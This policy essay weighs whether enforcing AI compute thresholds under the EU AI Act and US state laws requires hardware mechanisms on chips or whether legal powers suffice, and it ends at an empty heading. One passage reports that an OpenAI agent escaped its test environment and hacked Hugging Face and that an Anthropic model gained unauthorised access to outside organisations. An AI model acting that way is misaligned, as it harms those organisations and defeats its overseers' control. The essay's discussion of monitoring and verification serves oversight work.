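# Whether domestic AI compute regulation needs hardware mechanisms

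## Compute thresholds and what it takes to enforce them

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, and improve its outputs. The amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation. Since 2023, several governments have imposed legal duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

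A compute threshold works only if somebody can tell whether a company has crossed it, and for now regulators mostly learn that from the companies. One view is that a government can police the companies on its own territory with the ordinary tools of business regulation: reporting duties, information requests, subpoenas, inspections, audits, whistleblower protection and penalties (legal powers, for short). The other view is that it will also need hardware mechanisms, meaning features built into AI chips or their sealed enclosures that measure, prove or limit what the chips do. The dispute is hard to judge in the abstract because "compute regulation" covers rules that need very different amounts of checking, from a duty to publish a safety plan, which needs little, to a ceiling on how much of its computing a company may use for one activity, which needs a great deal.

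### Why legislators count compute

Legislators worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Developers can, however, estimate roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because they have to reserve chips and budget time for it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of the field, cites three further reasons from the policy literature. Training runs are detectable because they need physical sites that draw a lot of power. Compute is excludable, meaning that governments can restrict who gets advanced chips. It is also quantifiable in a way that training data and algorithms are not.

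The European Commission's more modest reason for using compute is that it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure that is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", according to its guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Whether outsiders can estimate it is a separate question, which California's legislature recognized. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law of September 2025, instructs the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, the department must consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it.

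Compute is still a proxy, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Ansari cites an estimate that the training compute of leading systems doubled about every six months over thirteen years, growing about 350 million-fold. The EU AI Act allows its threshold to be changed but has no formula for doing so. Growth in compute brings more models over a fixed threshold, while better training methods let some capable models stay below it.

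### What the laws require

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer may contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the classification stands, the developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025.

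Executive Order 14110 created a federal compute threshold in October 2023. It required reports from developers who trained models with more than a set amount of compute. It also covered providers of computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and a minimum network speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the states then took up the idea of a compute threshold.

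Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to adopt what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a common regulatory template. All three states define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can pass the threshold months after the first run ended.

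Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The states' laws differ mostly in timing and in what Illinois added.

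| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | State filing from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing a large developer needs before it may develop or operate a frontier model | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
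| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

New York is still setting up its enforcement. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has opened registration, and the state's attorney general announced an AI unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced related bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

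None of the three state laws requires a company to hand over the records behind its compute total. Each developer determines for itself whether it has crossed the 10^26 threshold, and its other duties depend on that determination. The Illinois audit, the strictest check in any of the laws, does not solve this problem. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary, unredacted, but the auditor's job is to check compliance with the framework and transparency duties, and only a company that already counts itself as a large frontier developer has to hire one.

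The disclosure statements have the same limit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a statement to identify the company's names and addresses, its main owners and its contact persons, but does not mention FLOP. But New York and Illinois both let the responsible agency decide what further information the form must contain, so a regulator could probably ask for compute figures without a new statute.

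How much this matters today is debatable, since a company that sells a leading model to millions of people gains little by denying that it trained one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's law as a deliberate bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. But the law provides little verification of compute. Ansari finds that the EU Act and the revoked US order also rely on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. In November 2026, a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on self-declaration. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including those about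 compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### From chips to FLOP

An outsider who wants to check a declared total can rebuild it from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Peak speed is the chip's rated maximum in operations per second. No training run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The third term corrects for this.

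Take a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and suppose it achieves 40% of peak. It then performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 69 million chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip working for one hour. A cluster of 100,000 such chips gets there in 29 days. The European threshold of 10^25 takes a tenth of the work: about 7 million chip-hours, which is 29 days for 10,000 chips or just under three days for 100,000. (A cluster of 100,000 of these chips has a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second, the capacity at which Executive Order 14110 drew its line for cluster providers.)

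The European Commission (2025) includes this hardware-based method in the annex to its guidelines. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces one of the annex's examples, a model trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips, for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, these figures imply that the chips ran at about 49% of peak.

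A second method estimates training compute without hardware data. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short fragment of text). Another of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the published figure. An auditor with access to the records for both methods can compare the two estimates. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* covers both methods and notes that complex model designs make the estimates harder.

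The share of peak performance is the least certain term in the hardware formula. If a company spent 69 million chip-hours on a model, the total is 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30% of peak, which is under the state threshold, and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%, which is over it. Even an exact count of chips and hours can therefore leave the legal question open when the total is near the threshold. The uncertainty doesn't matter when the total is far from the threshold. Even at 100% of peak, a chip of this speed needs about 28 million chip-hours to reach 10^26, so a company that can show it spent 5 million on a model is under the threshold whatever its efficiency.

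### Three kinds of rule

Current laws require companies to report on large models and manage their risks. To enforce the threshold in such a law, the regulator only needs to know whether each model's total compute is above or below it. Learning this a little late is often acceptable, since a safety framework or transparency report still has some value if it arrives a month late. Small errors in the total matter only for companies near the threshold.

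A rule requiring approval before a training run is more demanding, and none of the four laws includes one. New York and Illinois come closest on paper, since a large developer may not develop a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement identifies the company and doesn't cover individual runs, which the company can start without anyone's consent. To enforce an approval rule, the regulator would have to know that approved runs stayed within their terms and that no unapproved runs were under way, which would mean accounting for chips that nobody had disclosed. It would also have to find out quickly. In the example above, a large cluster crosses 10^26 in a month, so a rule meant to prevent a dangerous model from being created would fail if the regulator learned of the run the following quarter.

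The most demanding kind of rule caps how much compute a company may use for a given purpose. New York's legislature is considering a bill that would allow such caps, the RAISE Act 2.0, introduced at the end of October 2026. It would authorise DIGIT to limit the computing resources developers use for model training and automated AI research (research done largely by AI models themselves) when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years and require them to report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It also provides for state-licensed examiners to evaluate the companies' safety practices and risk assessments.

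To enforce a cap, a regulator needs to continuously track what the whole fleet of chips does and sort that work by purpose. The sorting is harder, because a company can run the same model on the same chips to answer customers and to conduct experiments, and the arithmetic may look much alike. Project plans, job labels and engineers' knowledge are better evidence of purpose than the operations themselves.

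Some rules can tolerate more unexplained compute than others. As a rough example, a company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose auditors can account for 95% of them, leaving 3.6 million unexplained each month. At 40% of peak performance, it would take about 19 months of unexplained compute to train one model over a 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold, so the gap is tolerable for that rule. At the European threshold of 10^25 it would take two months, which makes the gap harder to tolerate. For a rule that limits automated research to, say, 20% of the fleet, the gap is serious immediately, because a company that declares 18% could be using 23% without outsiders being able to tell.

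### Means of checking

Regulators can check what a company tells them in several ways, listed below in order of how much they intrude on the company and its equipment.

1. Company statements. The company declares its total, and the law punishes false declarations. This costs almost nothing and is roughly where current law stands on compute.

2. Records and logs. Cloud providers already keep data on chip types, chip-hours, network use and power draw, because they need it for billing and for catching fraud. Ansari rates this source as deployable now. Its main weakness is that each provider sees only its own customers, and a company that owns its data centres has no outside provider keeping a second set of books. Software can also sort such data by type of work. In one line of research it picked out AI training with 95% accuracy, though in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically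 tested it against customers who disguise what they run.

3. Off-chip sensors, such as power or current meters. These sit outside the chip and need no change to its design. Facility-level metering already exists and gives a coarse idea of activity, but power draw alone cannot separate AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

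4. Attestation, in which the chip itself signs a statement about its identity, software or activity that an outsider can check. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for operations performed, but the designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can reach them. A meter fit for regulation would need further research and development.

5. Chips that refuse unlicensed work. Here the hardware stops when it reaches a limit or lacks a valid licence, so the rule no longer depends on somebody noticing a breach and acting on it.

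Only the last two are hardware mechanisms in the relevant sense. They would also take the longest to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips in use had them. A government that wants to enforce a rule in 2027 will have to choose among the first three, backed by whatever legal powers it has.

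Those powers make the first three more useful. A spreadsheet of chip-hours is weak evidence if the company can edit it and nobody has the authority to ask how it was produced. It becomes much stronger when an investigator can demand the underlying logs, compare them with the electricity bills, and take sworn testimony from the engineers who scheduled the jobs.

### Who the regulator can reach

A domestic regulator has jurisdiction over the companies it oversees. Their managers are subject to domestic law, and the regulator can visit their data centres. Given the right statute, it can compel testimony, seize records and go to court when a company's answers do not make sense. It also deals with the same few companies every year, so it can keep track of which ones have misled it.

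A government that controls exports has few of these advantages once a chip has left the country. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. As Ansari points out, the controls assume that officials can verify who uses a chip after sale, detect diversion through third countries and prevent restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing through the cloud, but they don't give officials the means to do any of this. American officials cannot subpoena a warehouse manager in a country that declines to cooperate. A chip that could report its location or activity would give them information that no available witness there can provide.

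The difficulty is greater still between treaty partners, because the inspected party is a state with its own courts and secrecy laws, and it can order a company's staff to keep quiet. Ansari's main finding is that on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and built-in enforcement are the mechanisms treaty verification needs most, and that they are the least mature. For near-term domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, he considers the cheaper option of adapting existing chip counters and reserves sealed designs for uses that need higher assurance. So an argument for hardware mechanisms based on smuggled chips or a rival government does not automatically apply to a company headquartered in San Francisco.

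Regulation can be domestic to different degrees, though. New York's law applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so it covers firms whose engineers and data centres are elsewhere. The European Commission is in a harder position because most of the people who know what the chips did, and many of the machines, are across the Atlantic. In November 2026 it was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, for details of recent safety incidents. It can follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the European market, which companies with European customers have reason to fear. But it depends a good deal on what the companies choose to send for evidence of what the chips did.

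## The case that legal powers are enough within one country

The case for relying on legal powers rests mostly on the fact that a company training its models in California cannot easily move out of reach of a California court. A government can ask the company what it did with its chips and punish a false answer. People who take this view accept that hardware mechanisms may be necessary against a smuggler or a rival state, but they doubt that a regulator needs them against a company with a known address.

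### The argument from jurisdiction

An AI regulator has few companies to watch, and they advertise the models that bring them under the law, whereas a tax authority has to find cheats among millions of returns. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that because a small number of firms build frontier systems, their work is "relatively legible to the law" even without a large increase in what the state can do.

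These companies also have a lot to lose. Their managers live in the country, as do many of their engineers and customers. Managers risk a penalty if they sign a false declaration and prosecution if they lie under oath.

Large clusters also leave a paper trail. At $30,000 a chip, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, not including the building and the power connection. A company has to raise that money from investors, sign contracts with a chip maker or a cloud provider, and pay an electricity bill every month. Each of these parties keeps its own records, so if the company wanted to hide a big training run, its account would have to match documents it does not control.

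Legal powers have a further advantage when a rule depends on what the compute was for, because a regulator can demand project plans and interview engineers.

Hardware mechanisms therefore belong where the law does not reach: with exported chips, foreign data centres and states that do not trust each other. Within one country, a government can enforce compute rules without such mechanisms if it gives itself sufficient powers and uses them. Hardware mechanisms might still be convenient at home, and the statutes now in force may be inadequate. But much of the criticism of current law, such as the complaint that companies declare their own compute totals, concerns the statutes themselves, which a legislature can amend within a session or two. On-chip mechanisms are several years away from widespread use.

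Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, asks anyone who proposes a hardware mechanism to first name the threat and the assurance the regulator needs, and then derive the mechanism from these. He also notes that software may serve the same purpose. Applied to a domestic developer, his test gives a fairly modest specification. The threat is that a company understates a training run, and the regulator needs enough confidence to decide whether to investigate.

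Ansari sorts adversaries by what they can realistically do to a chip. Commercial firms would mostly tamper with firmware or rearrange their workloads. Only states with specialised laboratories could take chips apart and edit their circuits, and even they could not do it to thousands of chips. He argues that protection against commercial firms only has to make circumvention more expensive than compliance. Fines, lawsuits and the risk of being reported by a colleague also make circumvention more expensive, without requiring a new chip.

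However, Heim's test could well favour a hardware mechanism if the threat is a conspiracy that includes a company's leaders and most of the staff who know what is happening, or if the regulator needs an answer within hours. Heim does not reject such mechanisms in general.

Ball is more sceptical. He thinks compute governance suits only some of a government's domestic goals, and he has a separate objection about security and surveillance. He proposes regulating firms rather than models. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers who opt in, and these developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Under such a law, a regulator would seldom need to know whether a run used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, because the firm's duties would not depend on it. That removes much of the measurement problem for safety duties, but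 somebody would still have to measure compute to enforce a cap on how much a firm may use for automated research.

### From a developer's report to a sanction

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips of the H100's speed and reports that its new model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is under the American states' threshold of 10^26. At 40% of peak performance, that is about 42 million chip-hours. The report costs the regulator almost nothing to collect. Its main use is to commit the company to a number. If the number is wrong, the company may be liable for a false statement as well as for the duties it avoided.

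The regulator then compares the number with records that others keep. Purchase records show that the company has 100,000 chips, which could have worked 144 million chip-hours over 60 days. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, this comes to about 200 gigawatt-hours, which roughly matches the electricity bills. So the chips were busy, but the declared run explains only 29% of their work. The company replies that the rest went on answering customers and running small experiments, which is plausible. But the state laws count later training of the same model towards its total, and another 28 million chip-hours of such training would take this model over the threshold. The regulator now knows to ask whether the other work included that much further training, but doesn't yet have the answer.

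The comparison is easier where a developer rents its chips, because the cloud provider has its own count. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of the regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Identity checks like those at banks would establish who the customer is, and a regulator could combine the counts from several providers.

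The regulator then sends the developer an information request for its job schedules, a list of projects with the chip-hours each one used, and the number of parameters and training tokens for every large model. With the parameter and token counts, the regulator can estimate total compute independently of the hardware records. The company has to answer in writing, and the people who draft the answer are usually not the people who ran the jobs, so a false account already requires several people to take part.

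If the company's answers are inconsistent, the regulator can use subpoenas or inspections where the law allows. It can subpoena the company, but also its cloud provider, its chip supplier or a former employee, who have little reason to take a legal risk for the company. Inspectors can visit the data centre, check that the chips in the racks match the inventory, and interview the engineers separately.

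An outside auditor can do the slower work of picking jobs from the schedule, tracing each one to the chips it ran on and the team that ordered it, and checking how much of the remaining 102 million chip-hours stays unexplained. The result is more convincing when fewer chip-hours remain unexplained. The last step is a sanction, which may be a fine, an order to comply or, under some laws, removal of the model from the market.

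Few cases would reach the final step. A company has a reason to report the right number if it expects an information request, and to answer that request properly if it expects a subpoena. An employee's tip can also let the regulator start partway through the sequence, already knowing which documents to ask for.

The procedure is too slow for a rule meant to stop a training run before it finishes. Every step takes weeks or months, because companies have a right to respond and officials have to read what they send.

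### What regulators can do today

The European Commission has the fullest set of powers. It may ask a developer for its documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). Before making the request, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate the model (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission's *Article 92*). Under the draft procedural rules, that access could extend to model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS. The final rules entered into force on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations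 and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* includes failure to provide requested information properly among the grounds for a fine, so a company can be fined for inadequate answers even if it has broken no other rule.

These powers have two gaps when applied to compute. Articles 91 and 92 cover documents and models, but neither provides for surprise visits to data centres or sworn testimony. The Commission's competition inspectors can enter business premises and question staff on the spot. For models already on the market before August 2025, the powers also begin only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

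California leaves enforcement of SB 53 to its attorney general, who can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A false compute total may not count as such a statement, but a company that used one to avoid the law's other duties would still be in breach of them. The attorney general can also issue investigative subpoenas under general state law, but has no routine way of finding grounds for one, because SB 53 requires neither an outside audit nor the filing of compute records.

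New York's position is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and an attorney general who can subpoena companies suspected of persistent illegality. Its advantage is a dedicated office, DIGIT, which could take the first step of the sequence by asking for chip-hours and training totals in the disclosure statement. The outside examiners would have to wait until the RAISE Act 2.0 or a similar bill passes.

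The most useful federal law has been the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Its section 705 authorises the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and an earlier executive order delegates this power to the Department of Commerce. Section 705 was the main basis for the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, and Commerce began to demand reports by late January 2024, according to LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a legal memorandum written while the order was in force. So a federal agency has already required frontier developers to report under an existing general statute.

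This precedent has limits, though. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, and some Republican politicians and lobbying groups disputed its use for continuous reporting. LawAI found their arguments dubious, but no court had ruled on them. Congress last renewed the Defense Production Act in 2019, to September 2025, so any new order would depend on a later renewal. Section 705 also only lets the government collect information, so it couldn't be used to approve or stop a training run. Export rules apply when technology leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, so they are of little help in regulating an American company's own run. LawAI concludes that existing powers cannot support a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing frontier models.

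Some proposals in Congress would strengthen legal powers over AI, and others would weaken them. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Schatz and Warner that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. In October 2026 the bill had no date for a committee vote. A House discussion draft would instead override state laws on AI development for three years, which would presumably remove much of California's and New York's current authority. A hardware mechanism would face the same problem, because a regulator needs legal authority to read a meter or act on the reading.

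### The first uses of these powers

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the Office. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

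In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. She did not list compute among the subjects. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another and may then impose a fine.

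The Office then faced a harder case. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The AI Office made the demand after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

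In November the Commission asked the companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In early December it was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

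This record is fairly encouraging for the view that legal powers are enough. Both companies are American, and both replied to a regulator on another continent. The Commission also escalated as expected, from voluntary documents to formal requests and then to further questions. But it was slow. Fifteen weeks passed between the first requests and the reports of coming investigations, enough time for the cluster of 100,000 chips to carry out three training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The Commission was also asking about events that the companies had themselves made public, and nobody has yet seen how it would handle something a company wanted to keep secret.

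The main obstacle so far has been legal. The AI Act exempts research activities, and lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act on incidents during internal tests. Stanciuc reports that officials may treat such incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The same question could arise over a large model that a company trains and uses only internally. If the Act does not cover such a model, the Commission would have no authority to act on it, even if a meter on every chip measured the compute exactly.

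The United States has made more progress in securing promises from companies than in establishing legal powers. In September 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the January deadline.

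These auditors could become an important part of domestic enforcement, but the accord does not yet make them one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the published commitments concern how models behave, such as whether they gain access to systems in unexpected ways, and do not mention chip-hours. Still, auditors already working inside a company would need only a wider mandate to start checking its compute, and a statute could give them one.

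### Slowing development with auditors

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, makes the boldest claim for legal powers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government could already require American companies to slow frontier development "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". They propose starting with the crudest measure and refining it.

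The crudest measure is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. After that, companies might have to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, and publish all the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check how they divide their compute. Because of the publication rule, auditors would not have to decide whether a project counts as safety research, since few companies would want to publish work that gives them an advantage over competitors.

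An alternative to these shares would let companies automate their AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the long run, the group would prefer to limit the risk a company may create, as estimated by outside assessors. It concedes that this system would take longer to prepare and be difficult to carry out competently.

None of these options requires a new chip, so the proposal directly challenges the view that domestic rules need hardware mechanisms. The group does not reject such mechanisms in general. It wants domestic limits to become international as early as possible, and the case for hardware is much stronger for international limits.

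The auditors might be able to start soon, but they would probably need either a new statute or the companies' consent to have a rule to enforce. LawAI considers whether the president could use the Defense Production Act to allocate chips only to licensed developers, or to order unlicensed ones to put other work first. It says this would be a more aggressive use of the Act than any before, and an unlikely one, since no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Section 708 of the Act is a gentler route. It lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI mentions that such an agreement could set the pace at which training runs grow.

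A more serious difficulty is that minimum shares of 70% and 25% leave 5% of a company's compute for everything else, including the private research and training that the rule is meant to limit. If auditors could account for only 95% of the fleet, a company could double its private research without their noticing. The rule would be much harder to audit than the complete pause that precedes it, because any large training job during the pause would be a violation.

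### Whether the missing technical check matters

Ansari objects that every existing regime accepts the developer's compute figure without an independent technical check, and that nobody tested the American reports under adversarial conditions. On this view, the later steps of the sequence are of little use, because a regulator who cannot detect a violation will never send the subpoena.

Defenders of legal powers can answer that regulators don't need technical mechanisms to check a developer's claims independently, because a utility's bills, a cloud provider's invoices and a chip maker's sales ledger all come from outside the developer. Financial regulators work in much the same way. They compare a bank's statements with the records of the people it deals with, without monitoring hardware inside the bank. If current law doesn't require such records to be collected for compute, defenders can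 argue that it should.

Ansari himself largely agrees. He judges that cloud providers' records, customer identity checks, workload-classification software and control over cloud access are enough for the kind of reporting and licensing that the EU Act and the American order set up. He rates on-chip metering as only a qualified fit for domestic rules. He also warns legislators against laws that depend on mechanisms still being researched, because an unenforceable mandate damages the regulator's credibility.

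His support is qualified. The measures he lists as best suited to domestic regulation include a form of attestation, in which a protected area of the processor certifies the work it has done, though he says elsewhere that this still needs research. He therefore does not distinguish domestic from foreign uses quite as sharply as the argument from jurisdiction does.

The other reservation, that these domestic tools do not cover a company's own data centres, is harder to reconcile with the legal view. Purchase orders and electricity bills still come from other parties, and they are enough to show that the company could have trained a model above the threshold. But showing that it did requires the record of which job ran on which chips, which the company itself keeps.

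## The case for hardware mechanisms in domestic regulation

Supporters of hardware mechanisms think the weak point of domestic enforcement is that companies control their own job records. They want chips to produce these records in a form that companies cannot edit.

The most developed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts a small second processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering. The processor signs statements about the chip's work. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presents flexHEG mainly as a way for states to verify international agreements. The case for using a similar mechanism domestically rests on three claims: that insiders can hide violations from people who see only records, that regulators lack the skill to audit frontier developers,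 and that one technical system can serve several purposes.

### Why records may not be enough

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a developer that says it spends 80% of its compute on inference (running finished models) and 20% on training, when it is actually using the whole facility for one large training run. Over 60 days, 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 perform about 2.1 × 10^26 operations at 40% of peak speed. That is about twice the American states' threshold of 10^26, but the 20% declared as training would come to only 4.1 × 10^25, which is under the threshold. The company owns the same chips in both cases, and its electricity bills may not differ much, because both kinds of work keep the chips busy. A regulator could compare the claimed inference with what customers paid, but a company also runs models for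 its own staff, which produces no invoices.

A cloud provider might notice the discrepancy, because it can see which of a customer's chips are exchanging data. In a company's own data centre, the people who schedule the jobs also label them, so an auditor who checks the labels against the logs is comparing two records made by the same company. A former employee might come forward, but only if they knew what the run was for. A count that the chip signs does not depend on anyone coming forward. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues more generally that monitoring that isn't based in hardware is open to many easy forms of tampering, and that purely cryptographic proofs still require far too much computation to be practical for AI workloads.

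Even complete and honest records would need experts to interpret them. Petrie and Aarne expect manual audits to take skilled engineers a lot of time, because the engineers would have to rule out that a developer had designed a workload to look compliant, and developers may use very different architectures. With a hardware system, experts would do much of this work in advance, when they design and test the checks. The regulator would then read a signed result, for example that a given model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The company's trade secrets would also be at less risk, because the regulator would not need to see how it trained the model.

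The case for hardware mechanisms rests partly on spreading their cost over several purposes. Few governments would ask chip makers to redesign their products just to check one number in a transparency report. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes related mechanisms that could also show where a chip is, verify which chips are working together and enforce licences. Some of the same components could support export controls or help protect a model from theft. Because flexHEG's rules are programmable, a legislature could change a threshold without waiting for new chips.

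This is a good reason to think that domestic use would be cheap once such a system existed, but it doesn't show that domestic regulators need one. O'Gara and colleagues are themselves fairly cautious. They argue that research cannot wait until a need is certain, because hardware takes so long to reach production, and that the purpose of research for now is to create tools that governments may or may not use later.

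### When a penalty comes too late

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, adds an argument that does not depend on how good auditors are. Laws commonly work by punishing violations afterwards, but the memo argues that this may not be enough if a single violation could lead to a catastrophe so large that any later enforcement would be "moot". The accompanying report by Petrie and colleagues adds that a violation could leave nobody able to punish it. In either case, the rule would have to make the violation technically impossible, because making it unprofitable would not reliably prevent it.

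Current penalties give this argument some support. The largest civil penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, while the law counts a risk as catastrophic if the damage could exceed $1 billion. A company that weighed only the fine against the profit would take risks far too large from everyone else's point of view. In practice it would also face lawsuits and lose customers, but, like the fine, these come after the damage.

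The memo's argument applies to some rules much better than others. If a developer fails to publish a transparency report, the failure is not itself catastrophic, and a court can still order publication. Where the law requires approval for a training run, an unapproved run is more serious because someone may copy or use the model before the violation is discovered. Governments can also act in advance without special chips, by requiring permits and stationing inspectors on site. The argument therefore supports prevention in general, and it supports hardware only if these measures are too slow or too easy to cheat.

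The memo also sets a stricter standard than most domestic regulators would. It was written with rival powers in mind, so it requires a system that cannot feasibly be circumvented, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering.

### From a count to a licence

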